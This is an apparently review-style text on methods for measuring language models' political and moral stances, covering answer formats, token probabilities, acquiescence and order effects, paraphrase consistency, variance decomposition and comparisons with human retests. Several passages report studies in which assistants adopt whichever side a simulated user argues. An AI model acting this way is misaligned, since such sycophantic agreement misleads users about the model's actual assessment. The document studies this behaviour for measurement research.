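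The way testers insist on an answer also affects whether models give one. When the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job, the Llama 2 models largely stopped giving valid answers, while one version of GPT-3.5 gave more of them. The two versions of GPT-4 hardly ever chose an answer, whatever the threat.

For their remaining experiments, Röttger and his colleagues used the two models that most often chose an answer, a version of GPT-3.5 and one of Mistral 7B. Small changes in the question, such as asking for the model's "thoughts" instead of its "view", produced contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and on 14 for Mistral. The researchers also had the models write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts, still telling them to take a clear stance. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the majority of answers changed from agreement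 in the multiple-choice format to disagreement in the open one. The majority never changed in the other direction. This suggests that the format itself affects how likely the models are to agree, whatever the proposition is about.

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the ways people are likely to use them and making local rather than global claims. "This version of GPT-3.5 opposes the proposition when a user asks for a blog post" is a local claim. It is easier to support than "GPT-3.5 opposes the proposition", but someone who wants to use the model for something else learns little from it. A broader claim needs similar results across several formats.

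Forced choices remain common because they make it easy to compare many items. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), for example, describes two states of the world, asks which one the model would prefer, and accepts only "A" or "B". Models that can reason before answering get a version of the prompt that tells them to take their time. A preference that appears with only one version of the prompt would be hard to attribute to the model in general.

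### Ratings and token probabilities

A rating scale lets a model express weak agreement, unlike a yes/no question. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues chose a five-point scale because it gave them numbers they could compare across conditions. They also collected open answers, partly because models may tend to agree with whatever statement they rate. An average rating can hide how much the answers vary. A model that answers 4 every time has the same average as one that answers 5 three-quarters of the time and 1 the rest.

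Asking for a rating can change the result. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models political statements with ten different introductions, one of which asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The rating request shifted the models' measured politics far more than the other introductions did, and in no consistent direction.

If a provider reveals token probabilities, testers can read a model's distribution over the options without asking repeatedly. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* does this with a seven-point scale by comparing the scores of the digits 1 to 7 at the point where the answer should begin. The method fails if the model begins with something else, such as "Sure" or "As an AI".

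In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six post-trained models 414 questions about public issues to see how often the option with the most likely first token differed from the option in the written answer. The two differed in as many as 66% of cases for Llama 2 7B and in 13% for the larger Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but not all. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, although the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

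One remedy is to look at a later token. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) has models fill in a form and reads the probabilities of seven stance labels at the stance field. It measures their spread on a scale from 0 (all on one label) to 1 (an even split). The way the labels break up into tokens kept this measure from falling below about 0.35 even when a model was fully committed to one stance, so a little probability on the other labels is not evidence of doubt.

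Another remedy is to let the model produce only tokens that belong to one of the options. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes this method because many providers report probabilities for only the most likely tokens, which may leave some options without one. But a model restricted this way can't refuse. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) loses refusals at a later step, when it discards every first token that doesn't mean "yes" or "no" before calculating the share of "yes". Losing refusals matters less for questions of common sense than for questions about abortion, where refusals may make up most of the model's answers.

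### Replies to politicians

Open formats avoid some of these problems, but their results may not match those of multiple-choice questions. One large comparison uses WorldPOLL, a benchmark that *Whose Side Are You On?* introduced in 2026. It contains 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians from governing and opposition parties in 23 countries, with non-English posts translated into English. For each post, a model answers five differently worded multiple-choice prompts about whether it supports the post's position, opposes it, is neutral or is not sure. It also writes a reply to the politician and a comment for sharing the post. A second model, Gemma-3-27B, judges the stance of the reply and the comment.

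The researchers treat the multiple-choice answers as reliable if at least four of the five agree and none takes the opposite side. Gemma-3-12B's answers met this standard in 73% of 2,000 cases. In 48.9% of those, or about 36% of all cases, the multiple-choice answers, the reply and the comment all expressed the same stance. The temperature was zero throughout, so random sampling doesn't explain the gap. A tester who used only multiple-choice prompts would have credited the model with a settled stance about twice as often as one who required all three methods to agree.

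To find out why the methods disagreed, two annotators examined the 90 responses from 30 such cases. In 22 responses the model expressed its stance weakly or with qualifications, and in ten it addressed a side issue instead of the post's main claim. In nine it said there was too little context, and in five, all under multiple choice, it refused to answer. The judge had mislabelled only three. Many of the disagreements thus seem to involve hedged or missing stances more than firm support in one format and firm opposition in another. Judging errors may be more common than this sample suggests, because in a separate check on several models the judge got 11 of 70 replies and comments wrong.

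Users who request essays and other writing often ask for a particular side. If someone wants help arguing that immigration is good for the economy, the resulting essay is little evidence of the model's own leaning. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) therefore uses neutral requests as well as requests that favour either side, and treats the way testers construct their prompts as a possible source of error. "Auditing political and moral stance" describes tests that compare the help a model gives to opposing sides.

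### Long conversations

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stances persist through a conversation. A language model played a user who talked to each of 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese, for five turns on each of 38 topics. In one version the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, and in the other the user argued about the topic without ever asking for it. Each version had a user who agreed with a claim such as "abortion should be decriminalized in Brazil", one who disagreed and one who was undecided. A judge model then classified the assistant's last response.

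The median assistant's final stance matched both the agreeing and the disagreeing user's side on 50% of topics when the users asked for its opinion, and on 79% when they argued. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, since the judge could count conceding a user's points in an argument as agreement. But Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both users on only 8% of topics in the arguments, and Kimi K2 on 24%.

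The researchers also ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings and got the same verdict in 117, or 79.1%, so a difference between two single conversations could easily be due to chance. Classifying an assistant on one topic takes three verdicts, one for each user. If each repeats 79% of the time independently of the others, all three will repeat only about half the time. The researchers say that running each conversation several times and taking the majority verdict would remove most of this noise, but for comparing assistants they recommend reporting overall figures with confidence intervals. The verdict can also depend on when the tester stops. Of 289 sampled conversations judged at every turn, only 31.5% had the same verdict throughout.

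Role-play pushes models further towards taking sides. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, tested eight models in 20 scenarios, including one in which the model is the parent of a school athlete who thinks a competition is unfair. The scenarios increase the pressure over four stages and ask what the model considers non-negotiable. On a scale from 0 to 5, judge models rated commitment to a stance at 3.08 for direct questions and 4.47 for the role-play. Some of this rise is expected because the scenarios demand a commitment. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the model's own tendencies from those of the character it plays.

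### Reversing, shuffling and rewording

Whatever the format, testers can check whether a model is responding to the content of a question or to its form. To catch yes-saying, they reverse the statement. Suppose a model agrees 70% of the time that the state should abolish inheritance tax, and 60% of the time that the state should keep it. Let s be the rate at which it would favour abolition without any tendency to agree, and let b be the amount that this tendency adds to both results. Then

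s + b = 0.70
(1 − s) + b = 0.60

which gives b = 0.15 and s = 0.55. The habit of agreeing thus accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points by which support for abolition exceeded an even split.

Some models may lean strongly towards "yes". In the WorldPOLL results for five countries, the Israeli model DictaLM never consistently opposed any political group's posts. But some models may lean towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to classify legal texts, first by choosing between two labels and then by answering several yes/no versions of the question. In English, the models said "no" to questions like "Is this clause valid?" more often than their choices between the labels implied. Braun concluded that they favour the word "no" whatever it means in the question.

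Braun's counts for questions that began "Do you disagree" don't fit this conclusion. GPT-4o would have answered "no" 2,129 times out of 3,394 if it had been consistent with its choices between labels, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than consistency required. The original question always named the same label first, so a preference for the first label could explain the results for both kinds of question.

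Testers can check for such a preference by changing the order of the options. If a model agrees 90% of the time when "agree" comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, its average over both orders is 70%, but its answers depend heavily on the order. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options of each question ten times and found that for five of six models, the written answers changed less than the first-token results.

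Paraphrases are a useful check only if they keep the meaning. Researchers often have a language model write them, and some then check them by hand. Faulborn and colleagues checked all 178 of their rewritten statements and had to correct two. One scenario in *PoliticsBench* originally refers to a daughter's "social/moral standing", but one paraphrase refers to her reputation and another to her integrity. Those are different things to protect, so if a model answers these versions differently, it may be because the meaning changed, not just the wording.

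Reversed statements need the same care, because someone could reject both versions. Faulborn and colleagues reversed a statement in favour of a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections into one that calls it crucial to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to voters. Someone who wants an elected president to govern without parliament could disagree with both. For right-wing statements, the researchers subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree. They do the same for left-wing statements, then subtract the left-wing figure from the right-wing one and divide by two. A model that agrees with everything gets 1 for each side and 0 overall, so that tendency alone doesn't make it look partisan.

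### Which questions to ask

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) combined these checks and counted only the statements on which a model passed all of them. They took 239 policy statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, websites that compare users' answers with those of political parties. They prepared paraphrases, a negated version and an opposite of each statement, then gave them all to six models with different instructions and with the answer labels in both orders.

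They also drew 30 answers to every prompt. A model passed this part of the test only if the 95% confidence interval for its share of positive answers excluded both 45% and 55%. A result of 21 positive answers out of 30 would narrowly fail, so the model that favours abolishing inheritance tax 70% of the time would often count as having no clear leaning.

Larger models were generally more consistent. A comparison with six students used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Between statements and their paraphrases, Llama 2 70B scored 0.89 and the students 0.90. A consistent respondent should reverse its answer when a statement is negated, so for negations a score closer to −1 is better. Llama 2 70B scored only −0.36, and the students −0.69. Even people don't reverse their answers perfectly, so a few failures don't show that a model has no view.

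The results also varied by policy area. Among the statements that passed every test, the larger models favoured environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order, which right-wing parties usually emphasise. They had no consistent preference on migration and mostly none on foreign policy. Ceron and colleagues therefore distinguish a political bias, which may concern a single policy, from a political worldview, which requires consistent stances across many. Their evidence is stronger for saying that a model favours a bigger welfare state than for saying that it is left-wing.

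The choice of questionnaire also affects the results. Faulborn and colleagues criticise the Political Compass Test because its makers have published little about how they developed it, and because it contains loaded and irrelevant items, including one about whether astrology explains many things. They compared the test with political questions from the World Values Survey, a decades-old academic survey of social attitudes. No model was clearly right-wing on either, but GPT-3.5 looked further left on the Political Compass Test than on the survey.

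Answers to well-designed questions still need interpretation. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass Test statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone. Faulborn and colleagues treat these as opposite political responses, but someone could favour a generous welfare state that excludes those who turn down work. A follow-up question about that exception would show whether the model's answers conflict.

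### What neutral answers and refusals mean

Including "no opinion" or "it depends" among the possible answers shows how often a model declines to take a side. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Between 48% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. A forced choice would have recorded all of these neutral answers as preferences.

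Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of 16 values with the ranking implied by its forced choices in moral dilemmas. The two rankings matched better when the models could give neutral answers to the abstract questions. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that many of the neutral answers reflected weak preferences or none, since leaving them out made the remaining answers more predictive. When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, many gave so few decisive answers that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

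*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a much smaller effect in tests of social bias. Adding a neutral option rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than five percentage points, and when models still chose a side, their choices closely resembled their forced ones. A forced choice may therefore correctly show which way a model leans when it chooses a side, but hide how rarely it would choose one if it could stay neutral.

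A model may give a neutral answer because it has no view or because it is withholding one. Training can also teach it to answer neutrally on certain topics, whether or not it has a view. *Whose Side Are You On?* compared three base models with their post-trained versions and found that all three gave neutral answers more often after post-training. The rate for Gemma-3-12B rose from 3.1% to 22.1%. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) attributes a related habit, adding the other side's arguments when a user asked for only one, mainly to the developers' choice of style. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 42% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27%, but this difference doesn't show that Claude is less certain about politics.

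A model can also refuse a question about one person but answer it about another. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku declined a request for exit-poll predictions about Kamala Harris but not about Donald Trump. The details of the prompt may explain this, and the request was for a prediction, not an opinion. But if testers drop refusals, they compare the two candidates using different sets of models, and the remaining models may be those most willing to give confident answers.

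Forcing a model to choose does not by itself reveal a withheld view, because the same answers can have other causes. Suppose three models each say that they have no opinion on inheritance tax but favour abolition 90% of the time when forced to choose. One may have a leaning that it was trained not to mention. Another may tend to pick whichever option is listed first, much as the post-trained Qwen3-8B preferred certain digits. The third may be guessing what the user wants to hear.

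Nogueira and colleagues showed how easily pressure can create a stance. They picked 55 combinations of assistant and topic in which the assistant had stayed neutral with an undecided user. A simulated user then argued for one side in one conversation and for the other side in a second. The assistant ended up on the user's side in 92 of the 110 conversations. Since only 18 conversations ended otherwise, the assistant must have adopted both sides in at least 37 of the 55 combinations. It is hard to say that the arguments brought out a hidden view in those cases. But giving in to both sides doesn't prove that there was no view, because similar arguments also overturned 71% of the stances that assistants had taken with an undecided user.

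A model that answers neutrally may be withholding a view or may not have one. To tell which, testers have to check whether the model leans the same way in related tasks, and whether the leaning persists when statements are reversed and options are reordered. They can look for a trained norm against giving opinions by adding a system prompt that permits them. If the neutral answers then disappear, the norm was probably producing them, but the new answers still need the same checks.

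## Measuring how much answers vary and why

Ceron and colleagues used a combination of checks to identify the statements on which a model is consistent. The checks don't measure how much its answers vary, or how much of the variation comes from the wording.

Suppose a tester asks two models about abolishing inheritance tax in four wordings and draws 25 answers to each. Model A has a 70% chance of agreeing whatever the wording. Model B agrees every time under two wordings, 80% of the time under the third and never under the fourth. If the tester pools each model's 100 answers, both models agree 70% of the time, with a variance of 0.21 and an entropy, a measure of unpredictability, of 0.88 bits. The tester has to separate the answers by wording to see the difference. A's answers are equally unpredictable under every wording, while B's are nearly always consistent within a wording but switch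 between agreement and disagreement depending on the wording.

| Measure | Definition | Model A | Model B | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | Share of answers that match the most common one | 70% per wording | 95% per wording, on average | Which answer is the most common |
| Pairwise agreement | Chance that two answers match | 0.58 within a wording, 0.58 across wordings | 0.92 within a wording, 0.47 across wordings | How far apart two different answers are |
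| Entropy | Unpredictability of an answer, in bits | 0.88 per wording | 0.18 per wording, on average | Which answer leads, and any order among the options |
| Distance between distributions | Difference between the answer probabilities for two inputs | 0 | 0.53, on average | Noise within each distribution |
| Intraclass correlation | Share of the variance that lies between groups, here wordings | 0 | 0.81 | How large the variance is |
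| Logical consistency | Whether answers to related statements can all be true | Needs more questions | Needs more questions | Whether the answers are in fact true |

These figures use the models' underlying probabilities. Real samples would scatter around them.

### Agreement and spread

Modal share can be high by chance. A model that picks at random between two answers averages a modal share of 62% over ten draws, because one answer usually comes out ahead. WorldPOLL requires at least four of five answers to agree, a modal share of at least 80%, and such a model would meet that requirement three times in eight.

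A high modal share doesn't mean the most common answer is right, either. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict the emoji that goes with a tweet, five times per tweet at a temperature of 0.2. The models gave inconsistent answers for more than half the tweets. Even so, average modal share exceeded accuracy by 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3, so both models often repeated a wrong answer.

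Pairwise agreement for one input is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers:

agreement = Σ_k p_k²

For model A this is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Researchers often report the flip rate instead, which is the share of pairs that don't match. A's flip rate between wordings is 42%, even though the wording has no effect on its answers. Some researchers avoid this problem by comparing only the majority answer to each wording. A then looks fully consistent, because its majority answer is always "agree", and the results no longer show how much its answers vary. B's majority answers match in three of six pairs.

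The formula for entropy is

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is 0 when all answers are the same and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. B's entropy is 0.88 bits when answers to all wordings are pooled, but averages 0.18 bits within a single wording. The difference, 0.70 bits, is how much knowing the wording reduces uncertainty about B's answer. For A, the reduction is 0. Some researchers divide entropy by its maximum for the number of options, so that results range from 0 to 1.

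Entropy, modal share and pairwise agreement treat any two different answers as equally different. A model that divides its ratings evenly between 4 and 5 gets the same scores as one that divides them between 1 and 5. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions takes the order of the ratings into account. It multiplies the probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other by how far it must move, so a shift of all answers from 4 to 5 counts as 1 and a shift from 1 to 5 counts as 4. For yes/no questions, the distance is the difference between the two rates of agreement. With 25 samples per wording, two wordings that both have a true agreement rate of 70% will differ by about 0.10 on average through chance alone.

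Zhang and colleagues used a version of this distance to compare 106 models with people in the World Values Survey. They put 150,000 queries to each model and placed the answers on ten value dimensions. The largest distance between two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from the closest country. About 92% of the squared distance between models and people came from differences in averages, not in spread.

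### Logical consistency

If a model agrees that the state should abolish inheritance tax, it should disagree that the state should not abolish it. It should also agree with anything the first statement entails, such as that the state should not raise the tax. Over many answers, its rates of agreement with a statement and with that statement's negation should add up to 100%, and it should agree with an entailed statement at least as often as with the original.

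Rates can satisfy these rules even when single answers break them. If A agrees with the statement 70% of the time and with its negation 30% of the time, its rates are coherent. But if a tester draws one answer to each, A will accept both in about 21% of pairs and reject both in another 21%. Contradictions between single answers may therefore be just sampling noise.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, applied such tests to models with about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They had trained the models to answer questions or judge statements true or false. They measured paraphrase consistency as the share of paraphrase pairs that got the same output. One pair asked which team Ali Kanaan plays for and which team he is associated with. Consistency was 69.5% on a set of such questions and 25.8% on a set where the models had to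 complete facts about people. On the first set, consistency was 91.8% when the model's original answer was correct and 61.4% when it was wrong.

Hase and colleagues tested entailment with pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When the models judged the first statement correctly, they also judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. When they got the second wrong, they should have rejected the first too, but they did so only 16.5% of the time. This suggests that the models had often learned the two facts separately instead of inferring one from the other. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had only limited belief-like qualities. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the contrapositive test remains useful because it can detect models that give correct answers without connecting them.

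### Separating the wording from the noise

For yes/no answers, the total variance is the sum of two parts. One is the average variance within a wording, where p_w is the rate of agreement for wording w. The other is the variance of those rates around their mean p̄:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + average of (p_w − p̄)²

For model A, this gives 0.21 = 0.21 + 0, so wording explains none of the variance. For model B, it gives 0.21 = 0.04 + 0.17, so wording explains 81%. That share is the intraclass correlation in the table. A high value is a bad sign here because it means that answers resemble each other only when the wording is the same. It would be a good sign if the groups were different questions, because it would mean that the model's answers depended on what the question was about.

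With real samples, even A's four rates would differ. The standard deviation of a rate based on 25 draws is 9 percentage points, so A might agree 60% of the time with one wording and 80% with another. Testers should subtract this expected scatter before they attribute any difference to wording.

The decomposition also affects how precisely the tester knows B's overall rate of 70%. The usual standard error formula treats all 100 answers as independent draws and gives √(0.21/100) = 0.046. The resulting 95% confidence interval, 61% to 79%, doesn't contain the rate for any of B's four wordings. If the four wordings represent all the ways people might ask, the tester has four independent observations, not 100. The sample variance of their rates, which uses a divisor of three instead of four, is 0.227, so the standard error is √(0.227/4), or about 0.24. For A, treating the wordings as a sample leaves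 the standard error at about 0.046.

The right standard error depends on the claim. Someone whose product uses only these four prompts doesn't need to generalise to other wordings, and B's standard error is then only 0.02 because its answers to each prompt barely vary. Someone claiming that B favours abolition however people ask needs the standard error of 0.24, and four wordings provide only very weak evidence for that claim.

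For a model like B, adding wordings reduces the standard error far more than adding repeats. If the tester draws 250 answers to each wording instead of 25, B's standard error stays at 0.24. If the tester instead spreads the original 100 answers over 20 wordings that vary as much as these four, it falls to about 0.1. For A, only the total number of answers matters.

### Generalizability theory

Wording and sampling are only two of the conditions that can affect an answer. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and others developed for tests scored by human raters, extends the same calculation to any number of conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that researchers use the theory to estimate how far a score obtained under one set of conditions generalises to others they consider equally acceptable. The tutorial applies the theory to language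 models that rate how appropriately language learners express themselves.

Researchers first estimate how much variance comes from each condition and from combinations of conditions. Suppose a tester presents every statement in a survey with each of several introductory phrases. One phrase may raise agreement with all the statements equally, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The tutorial counts this shift as part of absolute error but not of relative error. Another phrase may raise agreement only with statements about taxes, which changes the ranking and so counts towards both. The tester can ignore the general shift when comparing how much a model favours different policies, but not when judging whether it favours a policy at all.

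Once researchers have these variances, they can predict how precise a different design would be. For N questions, V wordings and R repeats of each combination, a simple version of the formula for the variance of the average answer is

variance = σ²_question/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_question×wording/(NV) + σ²_repeat/(NVR)

Repeats reduce only the last term. If the tester cares only about a particular set of questions, the first term drops out. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, points out that the intraclass correlation is a special case of this approach. An auditor can use the separate variances to decide whether to add repeats or models, but a single correlation isn't enough for that.

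*How many prompts, models, and runs?* also warns that agreement between repeated runs with one prompt and one model, such as B's 0.92 within a wording, generalises only to that prompt and model. The tutorial treats the choice of acceptable prompts as a question of substance that statistics can't settle. If the tester decides that B's fourth wording changed the meaning of the question, the tester should leave that wording out, which raises B's rate of agreement to 93%.

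Scores can vary more with the choice of judge than with the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a safety benchmark in which three language models judged 141 responses from other models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself, though a further 12.4% came from wording affecting the judges differently. The responses were fixed, so this result concerns the wording of instructions to judges, not of questions about a model's views. But testers who collect essays or other open answers also need judges, and if they already use many wordings, adding a second judge may be more useful than adding another wording.

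Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology. Adding more test items can make this overconfidence worse, because the reported interval shrinks while the error from the choice of judge and prompt stays the same. In the safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges with no repeats would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single prompt and judge. Using five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times that baseline cost. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study that varies everything likely to matter, to find which factors cause the most variance before spending the rest of the budget.

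### Comparing noise with differences between models

Some researchers judge whether a model's answers are too noisy to interpret by comparing the noise with the differences between models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

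Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of ten answers to an identical prompt, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation of answers to 30 different prompts. The signal, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question. Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate the ratio in 117 cases, and it was above 1 in 49 of them. They rightly left it undefined in the remaining three cases, where the models had refused too often, since counting a refusal as zero variation would have made the models look perfectly steady.

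Two of their results show how much the ratio depends on the other models. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4o's ratings of how justifiable abortion is had a combined noise of 2.01, and Qwen2.5-3B's ratings of how justifiable homosexuality is had a combined noise of 2.02. GPT-4o failed with a ratio of 1.38 and Qwen passed with 0.94, because the 12 models disagreed more about homosexuality than about abortion.

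A model that consistently shares the common view can fail for the same reason. Suppose all 12 models say that perjury is hardly ever justified, and their average ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.2. A model whose ratings stay close to 1.5, with a combined noise of 0.3, has a noise-to-spread ratio of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, so it fails even though its answers barely vary. The spread between models is the right comparison for a claim that one model is more permissive than the others, but not for a claim that a model has a view.

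The formula also exaggerates the noise, because Nguyen and Ahmad add the two standard deviations to get a cautious upper limit. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual method is to square the standard deviations, add the squares and take the square root. That would lower GPT-4o's ratio on abortion to 0.97, which passes. Even that may be too high, since they sampled GPT-4o at its default temperature throughout, so its answers to the 30 prompts already include sampling noise. The ratio also describes a single answer, and the average of 30 answers is more precise.

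The 30 prompts differ only in the system prompt, which ranges from instructions such as "You are a typical human being" to requests for a more direct or friendly answer. The questions stayed the same, so the prompts don't measure wording effects in this report's sense. The instructions may also lead a model to guess what an average person would say instead of giving its own answer. Nguyen and Ahmad introduce the ratio as a test of validity but later acknowledge that it checks reliability. A model could pass on every question without expressing a view of its own.

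Two measures of variation can give opposite impressions when a model's answers change often but not by much. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed the system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of homosexuality differed from its original rating in 25 of 29 cases, a flip rate of 86%. But the ratings had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on the ten-point scale, and the noise-to-signal ratio was low, at 0.57.

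### How consistent moral judgments are

Published results on the consistency of models' moral judgments range from perfect agreement between paraphrases to contradictions in 78% of comparisons. Differences between the studies' designs explain much of this range.

The number of possible answers makes a large difference to how much a model's answers vary. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, about patients whose habits may have contributed to their illness. They ran each scenario ten times at a temperature of 1. The median modal share (the share of runs giving the most common answer) ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. Both extremes came from asking whether patients were responsible for their own behaviour, with 84% on a five-point scale and 63% on a seven-point scale. The scenarios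 also differed, but a finer scale leaves more room for answers to vary.

Hosseini and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 20% for five options, which is too low. A model that chose evenly at random would have a modal share of about 38% over ten draws, because some option will usually come up several times by luck. The models were still far above that. For statistical tests, the researchers average each model's repeats first, because ten nearly identical answers from one model are not ten independent observations.

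Yes/no verdicts look steadier. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 100 scenarios three times each, with and without reasoning. Verdicts varied between runs on zero to seven scenarios, depending on the model and mode. When scenarios were paraphrased, the models gave the same verdict on both versions 90% to 100% of the time. Only ten scenarios were paraphrased, though, so even a model that agreed on all ten could have a true agreement rate of about 70%. Some of the models also ran at temperature zero, which hides sampling noise.

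Easy cases also raise the average. In 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios, all five models usually gave the same verdict when they answered without reasoning. On the other 21, agreement between models was close to chance. Neither result directly measures how consistent each model is with itself, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that small changes to the text were more likely to reverse a model's verdict in cases where its verdict also varied between identical runs. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.71, depending on the model.

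The study used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models chose between five verdicts, such as that the narrator was at fault or that nobody was. Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail altered the verdict in 7.5% of cases. Retelling the story from another point of view or without the forum's jargon altered it in 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and found that all 100 preserved the core conflict. But a story in the third person no longer comes from someone asking for reassurance, so a model may have some reason to read it differently.

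Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the effect of the small edits largely within the noise, since the models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of unedited posts. That comparison overstates the noise, because a model had to give the same verdict in all three runs to count as agreeing with itself, whereas an edited post had to match the usual verdict only once. A model that departs from its usual verdict in 2% of runs will fail the three-run test about 6% of the time. Some of the 7.5% could therefore be a real effect of the edits.

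Changes to the instructions, such as asking for the explanation before the verdict, appeared to matter most. Verdicts under different structured instructions differed in 32.4% of cases, compared with 24.3% for changes in point of view. But for the instructions experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers of cases for each of four verdicts, and they had found that cases in which nobody was at fault were the most likely to flip. If such cases were rarer in the full set, this sample would exaggerate the effect of instructions relative to that of point of view.

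The highest rate of inconsistency comes from free-text answers. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open-weight models to answer three versions of a scenario while reasoning within one school of ethics, such as utilitarianism. With help from Gemini and human annotators, they translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the scenario and school.

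This method is more likely to find a contradiction in longer answers. If two answers contain 20 pairs of comparable claims, and each pair has a 5% chance of conflicting, 64% of such comparisons will contain at least one contradiction. The three versions also introduced slightly different moral tensions, which could justify different conclusions. With only one answer to each version, the researchers can't separate the effect of the prompt from sampling noise. Their result shows that these models' moral reasoning is often inconsistent, but it can't be compared with the 0 to 7% of verdicts that varied in Madur's study.

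A model's average answer can be stable even when its individual answers vary. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical prompts after several days or weeks. Claude Haiku gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time. Luna, which ran at a temperature of 1, gave the same answer 85.6% of the time, but its average stance across the items changed by only 0.001 because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A tester could reasonably describe Luna's general leaning on such items and still be wrong about its next answer to any one of them.

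### People asked twice

People also change their answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) uses a survey in which Americans recruited online rated 14 political statements on a seven-point scale. Most of them rated the statements again ten days later. In 8.1% of cases, the second answer was on the other side of the midpoint from the first.

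Two answers from Model B also clash 8% of the time when the wording is the same, and 53% of the time when the wording differs. A retest with identical questions would therefore make it look as steady as these respondents. A fair comparison has to rephrase the questions for people too. Ceron and colleagues found that six students and Llama 2 70B were about equally consistent across paraphrases.

Retests of people and models also measure different things. People may have changed their minds during the ten days, which would raise the human rate, or remembered their first answers, which would lower it.

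Bang and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B the age, party and other characteristics of each survey respondent and had it answer as that person. With several common ways of writing and adjusting these personas, its answers switched sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, about twice the human rate. Gemma 4's answers switched less often than people's did with all but one kind of persona. These rates show how steadily a model plays an assigned character, so they don't directly measure the consistency of its own views.

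The researchers then brought Qwen's rate down to 7.4% by giving each persona more specific opinions and sharpening its response distribution, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Since a tester can raise or lower a model's consistency this way, matching the human rate is weak evidence that the model holds views as firmly as people do.

Training can also produce consistency without better judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on its own assessments of its moral arguments. Afterwards, its verdicts stayed stable when the researchers reordered the material, and the share of its advice that was indirect fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But when given each side's account of the same conflict, it still agreed with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly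 more often than before.

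## Testing whether one belief or value explains many answers

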